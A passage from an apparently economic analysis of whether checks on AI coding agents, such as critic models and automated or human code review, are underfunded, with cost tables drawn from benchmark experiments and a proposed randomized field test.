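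Human review is also expensive. Bhati cites a figure from Google, where a developer spends about 60 minutes actively working on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. At $72 an hour, that time costs more than three times as much as a $20 automated review, even before counting the reviewer's time. Only part of this cost is for checking, because some of the hour goes to improvements other than fixing errors, and review also helps colleagues learn the code. Still, human review seems unlikely to be a cheap replacement for an agent's own tests. Anthropic, which sells automated reviews, says its customers' developers are stretched thin and often skim pull requests instead of reading them closely.

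If a later review will happen anyway, it lowers the value of an earlier check without removing it. Let *h* be the share of the errors caught by the early check that the later review would also have caught, and *k* the cost of fixing an error at that later point. The early check then saves an average of

(1 − *h*) × *L* + *h* × *k*

for each error it catches and the agent repairs. Suppose an escaped error costs $1,000, the later review would catch 80% of these errors, and each takes ten minutes to fix, at a cost of $12. The saving falls from $1,000 to about $210. The $0.11 check that prevents an error in 9% of tasks still saves about $19 per task. A $20 review that prevents one in 10% saves about $21, so it barely pays. Good human review can therefore justify skipping an expensive automated review, but rarely a cheap test.

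### What an additional solved task costs

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that whether a check looks worthwhile can depend on how the buyer counts. In their most accurate Terminal-Bench design, the critic saw the agent's full record and worked from the task's requirements. The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 55.1% to 64.6%. The paper gives only a cost range for its four critic designs, 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline. This design is probably toward the upper end, since showing critics the full record made them more expensive.

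| | At 1.13 times the cost | At 1.25 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cost per solved task | −3.6% | +6.6% |
| Cost of each additional solved task, in baseline runs | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The cost per solved task is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. The critic raises the success rate by 17%, so the cost per solved task rises only if the critic makes runs more than 17% more expensive. The cost of each additional solved task is the increase in cost per run divided by the increase in success rate, which at the upper end is 0.25 / 0.095.

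At the upper end, a buyer who looks only at cost per solved task would decline the critic. That is reasonable if a failure costs nothing beyond the wasted run, for instance when an automatic test detects it and the agent can try again. A buyer who loses money from each failure should count that loss as part of the cost. An attempt without a critic costs about $0.40, judging from the $0.47 average for a similar design, so one with a critic would cost about $0.50. The table shows the average total cost per task.

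| Loss from each failure | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| $1 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| $10 | $4.89 | $4.04 |
| $100 | $45.30 | $35.90 |

The critic saves money if a failure costs more than about $1.05, which is less than the cost of a minute of a developer's time. The 9.5-point gain probably includes some luck because it is the best result from 17 designs, but a gain of 6 points would raise the threshold only to about $1.67.

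If the buyer bears 5% of the loss and other people bear the rest, the buyer gains from the critic only when a failure costs more than about $21 in total. When a failure costs between $1.05 and $21, the critic prevents more loss than it costs, but the buyer has a financial reason to decline it. In this worked example, commercial pressure causes underfunding, but the experiment measured success and cost, not losses or who bears them. Some of its failures would also be obvious to a user, such as a run that stops halfway, and those tend to do less harm than failed work that looks finished.

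There was no such conflict on SWE-bench Verified, where critics raised costs by at most 4% and the success rate by at least 3.9 points. Each solved task became cheaper even if the smallest gain came with the largest cost increase, so a buyer who cares only about cost per solved task should also want such a critic. If a coding product lacks one, the more likely explanations are that its developers don't know about the gain, don't expect it with a stronger model, or don't want users to wait.

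### How to test for underfunding

No study cited here shows that a commercial agent's checking is underfunded. The counts of pull requests and releases are observational, so they measure how much review happens but not what more review would achieve. The survey records opinions, and the economic models show what could happen under their assumptions. Zhang and colleagues varied the checks while keeping the tasks the same, but they used a research harness and benchmark tasks without real users.

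An experiment could measure underfunding directly. A provider would take real tasks and run one more check than usual on a randomly chosen half of them. Human review and later tests would continue as usual, so the extra check would get credit only for errors that nothing else caught. Researchers would follow both groups for several months and add up repairs, outages and wasted time, including losses to people outside the buyer's company. Checking is underfunded if the extra check prevents more losses than it causes through token spending, waiting and false alarms.

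Such an experiment would have to be large, because serious errors are rare. If they occur in 1% of tasks and the extra check prevents 30% of them, each group needs about 15,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The checks would cost about $1,600 at $0.11 each, or $300,000 at $20 each. Estimating the cost of the damage would be harder, since one outage could cost more than thousands of small mistakes.

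To find out whether commercial pressure is responsible, researchers would also have to vary the incentives. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports an experiment they could adapt, which tested how liability, verifiability, reputation and competition affect markets for credence goods. For AI agents, researchers could randomly choose some customers to get a warranty against errors and others to get a trustworthy record of every check. If sellers then ran more checks, and those checks were worth their cost, the earlier incentives had been holding them back. If sellers still didn't run extra checks that were worth their cost, ignorance or habit would be a better explanation.

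Open-source projects may be the easiest place to start testing whether commercial pressure underfunds checking, because anyone can see how long a review took and whether maintainers later reversed the change. Contributors there also bear little of the loss from a bad change, so the effect, if it exists, should be large enough to find.
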